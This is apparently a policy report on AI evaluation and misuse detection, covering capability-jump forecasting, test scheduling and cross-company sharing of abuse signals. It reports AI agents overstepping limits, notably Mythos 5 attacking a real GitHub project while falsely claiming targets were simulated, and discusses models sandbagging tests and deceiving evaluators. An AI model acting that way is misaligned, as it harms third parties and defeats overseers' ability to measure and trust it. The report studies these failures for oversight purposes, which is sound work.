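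Two later investigations provide better evidence about Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed similar results.

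Anthropic separately replayed the original transcript from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This comparison is much fairer than the original runs because every model started from the same situation.

The replay is still biased against Mythos 5. The transcript existed only because a Mythos 5 agent had already gone a long way towards an attack, and another model might go wrong in situations the transcript never reaches. The replay is good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this attack in this situation, but it does not show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than OpenAI's in general. The original 122 runs cannot support a general ranking of Mythos 5 and Sol either.

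Testing several developers' models provided evidence that the problem was not confined to Anthropic. If only Mythos 5 had been tested, the incident could have looked like a fault in one model. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that similar behaviour across several developers suggests a stubborn problem and not a quirk of one company's training. He also drew on that summer's incidents in the developers' own tests, since a single Sol run would be weak support on its own.

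Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was less surprised. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said, adding that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. The unusual conditions make the results a poor guide to ordinary use. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty instructions explain only part of what happened.

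To rank models, the institute could give each one the same number of runs with the same checked instructions, in simulations where agents could not leave each other messages. It would also need to decide in advance whether to count actions or runs, and how to weigh a serious action against a minor one. Simulated targets would protect the public, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often say they believe a target is simulated anyway. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when models say this.

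### Companies that stay out

METR can test a developer's released models without the company's involvement, as it has done with several DeepSeek and Qwen models from Chinese developers. But it needs permission to examine a company's internal models or monitoring, so its finding about rogue deployments at four companies does not cover developers that did not take part.

The right to withdraw silently makes even the list of participants hard to interpret. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst monitoring had left before publication, an accurate report on the remaining four would still give readers too favourable an impression of the industry. There is no sign that this happened in METR's exercise, but the public could not have known if it had. A later assessment could fix this by publishing the list of participants at the start and saying who withdrew.

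A company that lets METR test its models but removes the most important details still appears as a participant, so readers may think it was more open than it was. Readers also have to trust METR's account of what is missing, because only METR and Anthropic have seen the full evidence from the second exercise.

The UK institute also depends on voluntary agreements for access to advanced models, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Yet it named both companies and published how many actions each model took, the kind of detail METR's report mostly avoided. The institute had a strong reason to disclose this, because its own tests had affected people outside the institute, whom it had to notify. A routine comparison that harmed nobody would create less pressure to publish, even if it found a larger difference between two developers.

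## How could a network detect a sudden jump in capability?

A capability jump is a rise in measured capability larger than the earlier trend predicts. To detect one, a network needs earlier results and a forecast made before the new results arrive, as well as side-by-side tests of several developers, which can show who is ahead today. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had both earlier results and a forecast in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that became its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released that year would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The forecast was badly wrong, but it was needed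 to judge how surprising the result was.

### A model of late warnings

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, calculate how late a warning is likely to come. They rank dangerous abilities by severity on a single scale. An AI system has a true level on this scale, which rises as developers improve it. Evaluators have tests for many levels, and they estimate the system's level as the highest at which it passes a test. The system fails every test above its true level because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail tests below that level if the evaluators haven't drawn out what it can do, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

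How far it falls short depends on the tests' sensitivity, which the model treats as a rate, *r*, per unit of the scale. Imagine dividing the stretch between a threshold *c* and the system's true level *y* into many thin slices. If a slice has width *w*, its tests detect the danger with a probability of about *rw* and miss it with a probability of 1 − *rw*. Evaluators overlook the crossing only if the tests in every slice miss it, so these probabilities multiply. As the slices get thinner, the product approaches

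chance of missing the crossing = exp(−*r*(*y* − *c*)).

If sensitivity varies across levels, *r*(*y* − *c*) is replaced by the area under the sensitivity curve between *c* and *y*. With constant sensitivity, the estimate is about 1/*r* below the true level on average, once the system is well above the bottom of the scale.

In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Strong tests are four times as sensitive as weak ones, and rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. The last column gives the average delay in units of the scale, counting only the crossings that evaluators notice.

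| Tests | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost none | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, very few above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, very few above | About 40% | 1.3 |

Weak tests work surprisingly well if they cover every level, because an improving system keeps reaching levels with new tests. They work much less well if evaluators run out of tests soon after the threshold. The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because many of the slowest detections have become misses. If the threshold itself is well above level 6, where there are few tests, evaluators miss more than 80% of crossings with either set of tests.

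Putting nearly all the tests above level 6 causes a different problem. Evaluators will probably still notice the crossing, about one unit later than with even coverage, but their earlier estimates will have been so low that nobody will have prepared for it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe abilities.

Competition may upset that balance. In one simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then cut spending as commercial pressure grows. Their estimates of danger stay accurate until models become too capable for the early tests to measure, and then quickly fall further below the true level. A developer could therefore have a good record right up to the point where its estimates start to fail.

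### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. One is that tests never raise false alarms. If some do, the estimate of a model's capability can be too high, because it is the highest level passed and a single false success can determine it. Adding tests can make the error worse. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests that are far beyond a model's ability, and each has a 1% chance of recording a success by mistake, perhaps because an answer leaked or the scoring program is faulty. There is a 63% chance that at least one test will record a false success.

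Someone should therefore read the transcript of a surprising success before the network raises an alarm. Bova and colleagues also warn that people working to a deadline may dismiss a true warning as a false alarm.

Another assumption is that evaluators can rank their tests by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason to doubt this. Irregular, an evaluator whose tests include real software and hardware, found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges in one set, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but neither model did worse on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. If difficulty is this hard to judge within cyber-offence, a single scale that also covers biology and deception is even less plausible.

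The percentages in the table depend on these assumptions, and on the new tests' errors being independent of the old tests' errors. The advice to test on both sides of a threshold depends much less on them, because evaluators are unlikely to notice an ability that none of their tests would reveal.

### What more evaluators add

Suppose a new model can carry out a certain attack, but only in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who makes 50 independent attempts has a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of seeing no success. If five evaluators make 50 attempts each and their errors are independent, there is a 0.6% chance (0.98<sup>250</sup>) that all five will miss the ability.

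Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all five evaluators share a blind spot that hides the ability completely. For example, they might all use a program that stops the model before it can finish. The chance of missing the ability is then 20% plus 0.6% of the remaining 80%, or about 20.5%. Adding a hundred evaluators who use the same program would lower it only to 20%.

Using different methods helps much more. If five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of a blind spot, any one of them misses the ability 49% of the time, but all five miss it only 3% of the time. Individually, they are no better than evaluators who share a program. When all five share a program, moving just one to an unrelated method would cut the chance that they all miss the ability from 21% to about 11%.

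Evaluators still need shared tools to compare their results. A network could ask each evaluator to run a small common set of tests, with the same settings and reference models, and to spend most of its remaining time on its own methods. The common tests would show how much a new model had improved, and the evaluators' own methods might find what those tests miss. Besides using different software, evaluators should vary who writes the tasks, which tools the model gets and how long it can work.

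More evaluators also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of raising one, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five will. The network would do better to treat one report as a reason to check, by having a second evaluator read the transcript and try to repeat the success, than to wait until two evaluators have seen the ability. With independent errors, waiting would raise the chance of missing the ability from 0.6% to 6%.

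### A jump or a new trend?

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has the best public data series for trying out these ideas. Like METR, AISI calculates time horizons, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then landed well above both trends.

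Whether a result counts as a jump depends on which trend it is compared with. Suppose the best model can complete tasks three times as long as the best model could eight months earlier. This looks like a jump compared with the November trend, which predicts a doubling, but it is slightly short of the February trend, which predicts a factor of 3.3. A network should therefore record its forecast, including the uncertainty, before testing a new model. Bova and colleagues similarly suggest stating in advance which results would support the current estimates and which would suggest that they are biased.

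AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The two models came from different companies, so a peculiarity of one company's training is unlikely to explain the jump. They were good evidence of how capable the best models had become, but because both appeared in April 2026, they were very little help in estimating how quickly the next ones would improve.

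A sudden jump in capability is difficult to detect. Suppose the length of tasks that the best model can complete has been doubling every 4.7 months and is now one hour. After another 4.7 months, a new model completes four-hour tasks instead of the two-hour tasks expected from the trend.

| Explanation | Today | After 4.7 months | After 9.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
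| One jump, then the old trend | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| New trend, doubling twice as fast | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |

When the surprising model arrives, a single jump and a new trend fit the results equally well. Their predictions for the next model differ only by a factor of two, so evaluators would need a test that can distinguish eight hours from 16. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of those six every time, and Mythos Preview completed all six. AISI also had few human timings for these tasks, so its longest estimates were the least certain.

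AISI checked whether the February trend depended on a single model. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks implied 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. These results make the February trend more credible, but they don't settle what happened after April.

Later results on harder tests provide some evidence. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zero Energy, another simulation, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

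Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that no security team was defending the network. Both facts make the result a poor guide to what would happen at a real company. But Sol failed to solve the range at all, so the test being easier than intended doesn't explain the improvement.

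Zero Energy also can't measure the size of the jump. A rise from 0% to 100% could mean that Sol was just below the required level and Astra just above it, or that they were far apart. Results from a second evaluator, Irregular, are more informative here because its challenges vary in difficulty. Irregular also found a sharp rise, from 27% average success with Sol to 59% with Astra on a separate test of complete attacks, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges in its main set.

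AISI saw no evidence in December that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and progress had still exceeded them. Faster growth now looks more likely than an isolated jump in April, but results from different tests don't give a new doubling time.

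Steady growth can escape notice too. Suppose the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and a developer releases a model every two months. Each model could complete tasks about 34% longer than the last. If the developer raises an alarm only for an increase of at least 50%, it would never raise one, even though after two years its models could complete tasks 34 times as long. Evaluators can also miss steady growth if they recalculate the trend after every release, because each surprising result raises what they expect from the next model. A network therefore needs fixed thresholds that trigger an alarm however gradually models reach them.

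### Why tests miss abilities

Weak elicitation can hide even a very reliable ability. AISI limits each attempt in its time series to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, according to Help Net Security. Under AISI's limit, a typical run would have ended about 3% of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

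AISI accepts this loss of sensitivity because the limit makes old and new results comparable. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Replacing saturated tests takes time. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, the best models will be more than twice as capable by the time such a test is ready, so its designers have to make it much too hard for the models available during development. Institutes in a network could each build a different hard test and share it, which would give them all a wider range of difficulty than any could produce alone.

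A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. Bova and colleagues cite experiments in which Apollo Research saw this happen on tests of dangerous abilities, but they leave it out of their own calculations. The effect could be large. Suppose the model with the 2% success rate recognises the test in nine attempts out of ten and then always fails on purpose. Its success rate falls to 0.2%, and five evaluators with 50 attempts each miss the ability 61% of the time instead of 0.6%. Because all the evaluators would be testing the same model, adding more would help only a little unless some had tests that the model was less likely to recognise.

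Bova and colleagues expect the sensitivity of evaluations to change as models improve. A model that is just becoming capable of deception may deceive people only in situations that suit it, so evaluators have to test many situations. As the model improves, it may deceive people in more situations and become easier to catch, until it also learns to deceive the evaluators. If a developer uses training to suppress each dangerous behaviour it notices, the model's remaining dangerous behaviour may be harder to detect.

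A danger score can fall without the model becoming safer. If a model gets better at ordinary programming but worse at hacking tests, evaluators should check whether it is refusing tasks or deliberately failing them.

Some abilities appear only after release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways to make an existing model more capable without training a better one. People can give it more computing power for each task, build better tools around it, or combine it with something its developer never had, such as secret information about software flaws. Big Sleep, for example, is a Google DeepMind system that gives a language model tools including a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a "zero day", a software flaw unknown to the program's makers.

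Once it is known how to build such a system, others can copy it cheaply, while training a new frontier model remains very expensive. Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate every use before release. They favour asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. This standard is much more practical, but the answer will go out of date when computing becomes cheaper or somebody builds a better tool, so evaluators would have to retest old models as well as test new ones.

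Developers can also improve a model without giving it a new name. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in three of ten. A network that recorded only the model's name would have treated two checkpoints with different capabilities as the same model.

### How much time does a warning buy?

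A warning about a closed model gives defenders time to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same things without the developer's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how much time they have by matching each open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar performance. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On AISI's simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about six months.

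Defenders who rely on published results get only part of this time. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and AISI published the Zero Energy result about three months later. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a comparable open-weight model will appear between January and April 2027, one to four months after AISI's publication. People who had already seen OpenAI's assessment or AISI's unpublished results had more time.

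Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the announcement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, thinks open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's will probably arrive during 2027.

The lag could turn out longer. AISI measured it on open-weight models that had caught up with the frontier of February 2026, and cautions that such models may not match the jumps of April as quickly. The lag could also be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

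Low prices help attackers as well as evaluators, because repeated attempts make it easier to find and use an ability that a model shows only rarely. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. If an attack works 2% of the time, 71 independent attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success.

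With so little time, a network should issue its warning based on the level a model has reached, and work out afterwards whether it has seen a jump or a new trend. In the example above, evaluators needed another 4.7 months to find out which it was, and by then an open-weight model might already have matched the first surprising result.

### When to test

Evaluators can test models at release, on a calendar, or whenever capability has grown by a set amount.

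| Schedule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At release | The developer can still hold the model back | Misses dangers during earlier internal use and gains after release |
| On a calendar, such as every three months | Finds gains in models that people already use | May be too slow when progress speeds up |
| After set growth, such as each doubling | Becomes more frequent when progress speeds up | Needs a quick and reliable measure of growth between full tests |

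Testing every six months would be too slow for cyber-offence. A model that crossed a threshold just after one round would go unnoticed for six months, which is longer than the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag. Between rounds, capability would grow by a factor of 2.4 at a doubling time of 4.7 months, or by a factor of eight if the doubling time fell to two months. Bova and colleagues also warn that infrequent measurement can lead to surprises, including capabilities beyond a danger threshold. With testing every three months, the average wait for the next round would be six weeks, plus the time needed for testing.

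Testing each time capability grows by a set amount is the best of the three options in principle, because it limits how far a model can advance unseen. But evaluators would need to detect that growth before running the full tests. They could estimate it by running a short set of common tests on each new checkpoint or by tracking the computing power used in training. Either method might miss a jump confined to one dangerous skill, and models would eventually score too close to the maximum on the short tests to show further growth, as happens with other tests.

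A network would therefore need both frequent short tests and more thorough assessments. Developers could run the short tests every few weeks during training and internal use, and call in evaluators for a full assessment when scores rise by a set amount. Every three months, evaluators could also retest the leading released models with the best tools available, even if nothing seemed to have changed. Computing costs needn't prevent this. At the median cost of $168 each, a dozen successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, although the staff time needed to build the test and read the transcripts costs much more.

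A full test before release matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them afterward. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, shortly before the announced release date for the model's weights. The UK and US institutes had therefore completed at least a preliminary assessment while the developer could still change its plans.

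Testing models at release may become less useful. Goemans and colleagues discuss models that would keep learning while people used them, so a model that was safe at first could later become unsafe. Evaluators would never have a final version to test, so they would have to test at regular intervals and whenever there were signs that the model's capabilities had grown.

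## How could misuse spread across several AI services be detected?

A network needs information about users to detect misuse, because capability tests can't show whether anyone is misusing a model. Each developer has this user information only for its own service.

### What one company sees

An AI company knows which account sent a request, when it arrived and how much text the model processed. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon can all trace requests to an authenticated account. They also have billing records, and Anthropic may collect identity documents in some circumstances.

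Companies often delete conversations within a few months. OpenAI normally keeps the logs it uses to monitor its developer platform for abuse for 30 days, and Google keeps its logs for 90 days on standard terms. OpenAI can also agree to leave a customer's content out of the logs. If another company warned OpenAI about an account six weeks after a suspicious conversation, OpenAI might no longer have a record of what was said.

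Companies find suspicious accounts with automated classifiers and human investigators. Anthropic used both to identify 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

Many requests from criminals look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or part of an attack, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request separately. In one case, Russian-speaking users obtained code that was not malicious in itself and probably used it in malware, but OpenAI could not verify what they did outside its service.

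An account doesn't always correspond to one person. DW reports that extremists have split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, so one account may have several users. By contrast, a group of Korean-speaking malware developers seemed to use several OpenAI accounts, each for a different task. OpenAI could connect these accounts because they were all on its service. If the group had used a different company for each task, each company would have seen only one of the tasks.

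Stolen API keys make misusers even harder to identify. An API key is a kind of password that programs send with their requests to a model, and the developer uses it to bill the customer. The developer's records therefore attribute a thief's requests to the key's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month using only stolen keys. Another group stole one firm's keys to several AI providers, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A company that noticed one of those attacks would not have known about the others unless somebody told it.

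### Evidence that people combine services

OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts by October 2025, and it increasingly found people using several models. An influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently for another company's video model. Some Chinese-speaking users asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), such users typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out their plans.

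That pattern may partly reflect what OpenAI could see. It can read plans typed into ChatGPT, but it has no record of people who plan elsewhere and never use ChatGPT. It also couldn't confirm that the Chinese-speaking users went on to use DeepSeek.

OpenAI had firmer evidence in another case. Anthropic published a detailed report on an influence operation in 2025, and OpenAI recognised the people behind it as the ones it had removed the year before in an operation it called "A2Z". OpenAI credited the report with making the connection possible. The two companies had evidence about the same people at different times, but OpenAI made the connection only after Anthropic had finished its investigation and published the result. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model.

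Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge studied how the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram used AI. Her research, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members, is the most detailed public account of one organisation using many services. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said that both main factions had special units to manage accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. These units asked the models questions and passed the answers to commanders, so most fighters never had an account. Some trained users moved to another account when a company blocked the first.

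The study relies on former members' memories, and it doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's attacks or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. It also doesn't trace a particular request that one company refused and another answered. But the study makes such switching much more plausible, because the group already had people whose job was to manage accounts with several companies.

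People refused by one service may also get help by switching to another, because services differ in what they refuse. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tested more than twenty models, and three in five failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

The companies' replies to Juelich's study mostly concerned their own models. tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, says that Google found Gemini's answers too vague to enable real misuse and that Meta said the research mostly involved older versions of its models. Anthropic replied that no company can prevent all misuse alone. Google may be right about Gemini, but a vague answer from one model could still help someone who has the missing details from another. *Adversaries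 Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself.

### What companies could share

Companies can tell one another about suspicious users in several ways. The table runs from the least revealing to the most.

| Information | How another company could use it | What it reveals about users |
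|---|---|---|
| Description of tactics | Look for similar behaviour among its own users | Usually nothing about a particular person |
| Technical indicators, such as the address of an attacker's server | Search its records for the same address | Little, though innocent people may share an internet address |
| Scrambled account identifiers | Check whether it has the same customer | That another company considers this customer suspicious |
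| Conversations | Judge whether separate requests belong to one project | Potentially very private information |

Descriptions of tactics stay useful even when people change their names and email addresses, as the A2Z case suggests. But somebody has to read each report and compare it with the company's own cases, which takes time and depends on judgement.

Computers can search for technical indicators quickly. Anthropic's September report lists internet addresses and Telegram groups that attackers used, and OpenAI says it passed indicators from several cases to industry partners. Publishing an indicator helps companies that have no private channel, but attackers can then see what they need to replace. A network could circulate new indicators privately and publish them later.

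Public sources don't show AI developers routinely matching customer account identifiers with one another. Doing so could help detect misuse, because even groups that appear to work for a government make mistakes. For example, OpenAI banned accounts that showed signs of serving Chinese intelligence, and at least one was reportedly registered with an email address that also sent phishing messages.

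Companies would need to share conversations only in a small number of cases. If two companies find that they share a suspicious customer, investigators may have to read both sets of requests to see whether they are parts of the same effort. The investigators could first exchange short summaries, then ask for the full text only if the summaries suggest serious harm and the law allows it.

### Finding shared customers without exchanging lists

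A company could run its suspicious customers' email addresses and phone numbers through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length, and send the strings to a rival. The function is hard to reverse, but the rival could apply it to every address it knows, or to every possible phone number, and look for matches. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, few enough for a computer to try them all. Hashing these details therefore offers much less privacy than it seems to.

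Private set intersection is a better method. It lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, the companies turn each identifier into a number *h*. The first company raises *h* to a secret power *a*, and the second raises it to a secret power *b*. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to what it has received. Since

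(*h*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = (*h*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup>,

an identifier on both lists produces the same final number whichever company scrambled it first.

Suppose an email address is converted to the number 2, and the two companies' secret powers are 3 and 5. The first company sends 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, and the second raises this to its own power to get 8<sup>5</sup> = 32,768. In the other direction, the second company sends 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, and the first raises this to its own power to get 32<sup>3</sup> = 32,768. The final numbers match, so both companies had the same address. Real systems use far larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which makes it impractical to work out the other company's secret power.

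If each company returns the other's scrambled entries in their original order, both can tell which of their customers matched and how long the other's list is. A dishonest company could add people it was merely curious about, so a network would have to limit the lists' length and check a sample of entries against the evidence for including them.

The method finds only exact matches, so it will miss someone who registers with different details at each company. A stolen key will point to its owner instead of the thief. Companies could compare phone numbers and payment cards as well as email addresses, but this would create more false matches because families and businesses share cards. Matching would probably work best against careless users, while descriptions of behaviour may be more useful against an organised group like the one in Juelich's study.

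### Why a second flag can help so much

Suppose 10 million people have accounts with the same two AI companies, and 100 of them are malicious. Each company has a detector that flags 95% of malicious users and 0.1% of other users.

One company will flag 95 of the 100 malicious users, along with 0.1% of the 9,999,900 innocent ones, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the detector sounds very accurate. If an investigator spends half an hour on each flag, checking them all takes about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

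Suppose an investigator looks only at people whom both companies have flagged. If the detectors' errors are independent, the chance that both flag an innocent user is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, so about ten innocent users remain. The chance that both flag a malicious user is 95% × 95%, or about 90%. The investigator now has about 100 people to check instead of 10,095, and about 90 of them are malicious.

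This result depends on matching the accounts and on the errors being independent. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails.

| Who gets a check | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone flagged by one particular company | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| People flagged by both, with both conditions met | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| The same, but companies can match only one in ten malicious users | 10 | 9 | 47% |
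| The same as the second row, but half of the innocent people flagged by one company are also flagged by the other | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |

The third row assumes that companies can still match all the innocent users, who have little reason to register under different names. The main loss is in sensitivity, because the network now misses 91 of the 100 malicious users. Investigators might not notice, because nearly half of the flags they check would still be correct.

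In the last row, most of the benefit disappears because both detectors make the same mistakes. This could easily happen when a security engineer testing her employer's defences asks both companies' models about breaking into computers, since both detectors may react to the same words. Companies should therefore measure how often their false alarms coincide before relying on a second flag. They also need to record where each flag came from. Otherwise, if one company flags a customer only because another did, a third company could mistake a single suspicion for two.

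Someone who divides a harmful project between two services can be hard to detect because each part may look harmless. Suppose each service's detector flags only 30% of such people. If the detectors' errors are independent, both will flag only 9%. The companies could make their detectors more sensitive, so that each flags 60% of these people but also 1% of innocent users. Both would then flag 36 of 100 malicious users, along with 1,000 innocent ones. Each company would also have to enter about 100,000 innocent people into the matching system, instead of 10,000.

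A rule that requires flags from two services is therefore good for deciding whom to investigate first. It shouldn't replace each company's own investigations, because someone who is dangerous on one service may use another only for harmless tasks, such as correcting spelling.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 lets its six members share some of this information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deliberately narrow scope focused on national security and public safety, including biological and advanced cyber threats. A scam that used several chatbots would probably not qualify. Before the agreement, the Forum helped companies notify researchers at other firms about weaknesses Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's threat reports.

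In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. This should help companies defend against the same techniques. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could have a good or a harmful purpose. But the Forum didn't say in this update how many warnings about users the members exchanged, how quickly they acted or whether they closed any accounts as a result, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works against people who move between services.

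The agreement also covers only Forum members, which run four of the six services named in Juelich's study. Grok and DeepSeek are outside it, so it covers only six of the 15 possible pairs of services. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would help if Grok's developer joined. DeepSeek is a harder case because Forum members accuse it of copying their models. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that the study led to calls for the United States and China to act on terrorist misuse of chatbots.

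### Sharing information about model copying

The best-known information exchange between Forum members in 2026 concerns unauthorized distillation, which threatens their own business. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but a competitor can send another company's model huge numbers of requests and train on the answers without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect such copying, identify who is responsible and stop it. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

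In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models. It made further accusations against Chinese firms in its September threat report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The American companies have not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director gave Congress a safety reason for the exchange. He said that copying transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. This concern is reasonable, but the companies also have a lot of money at stake. American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs the country's AI developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with the findings.

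The exchange shows that rivals can cooperate on suspicious customers when they all stand to lose money, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so for a crime that costs them nothing. Even in this exchange, companies share only limited information because they don't know what competition law allows, according to people familiar with the work.

### A threat fusion centre with government

Companies can compare what users do on their services, but they don't have a government's secret intelligence. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot detailed questions about an unusual piece of laboratory equipment, and the company sees nothing alarming. An intelligence agency knows that a hostile group is trying to buy that equipment but doesn't know that one of the group's members uses the chatbot, so neither the company nor the agency can recognise the danger alone.

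Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where government agencies and AI companies would share information. Its staff would have security clearances and work on classified computer systems. Agencies would tell companies which threats to look for, and companies would report suspicious behaviour after removing sensitive details. The companies could also use the agencies' intelligence to design better classifiers and test models against realistic threats.

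She wants the centre to prioritise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Cyberattacks are common, and governments and companies already have ways to exchange unclassified information about them. Biological cases are rare, and she says government and industry have no established way to share information about them.

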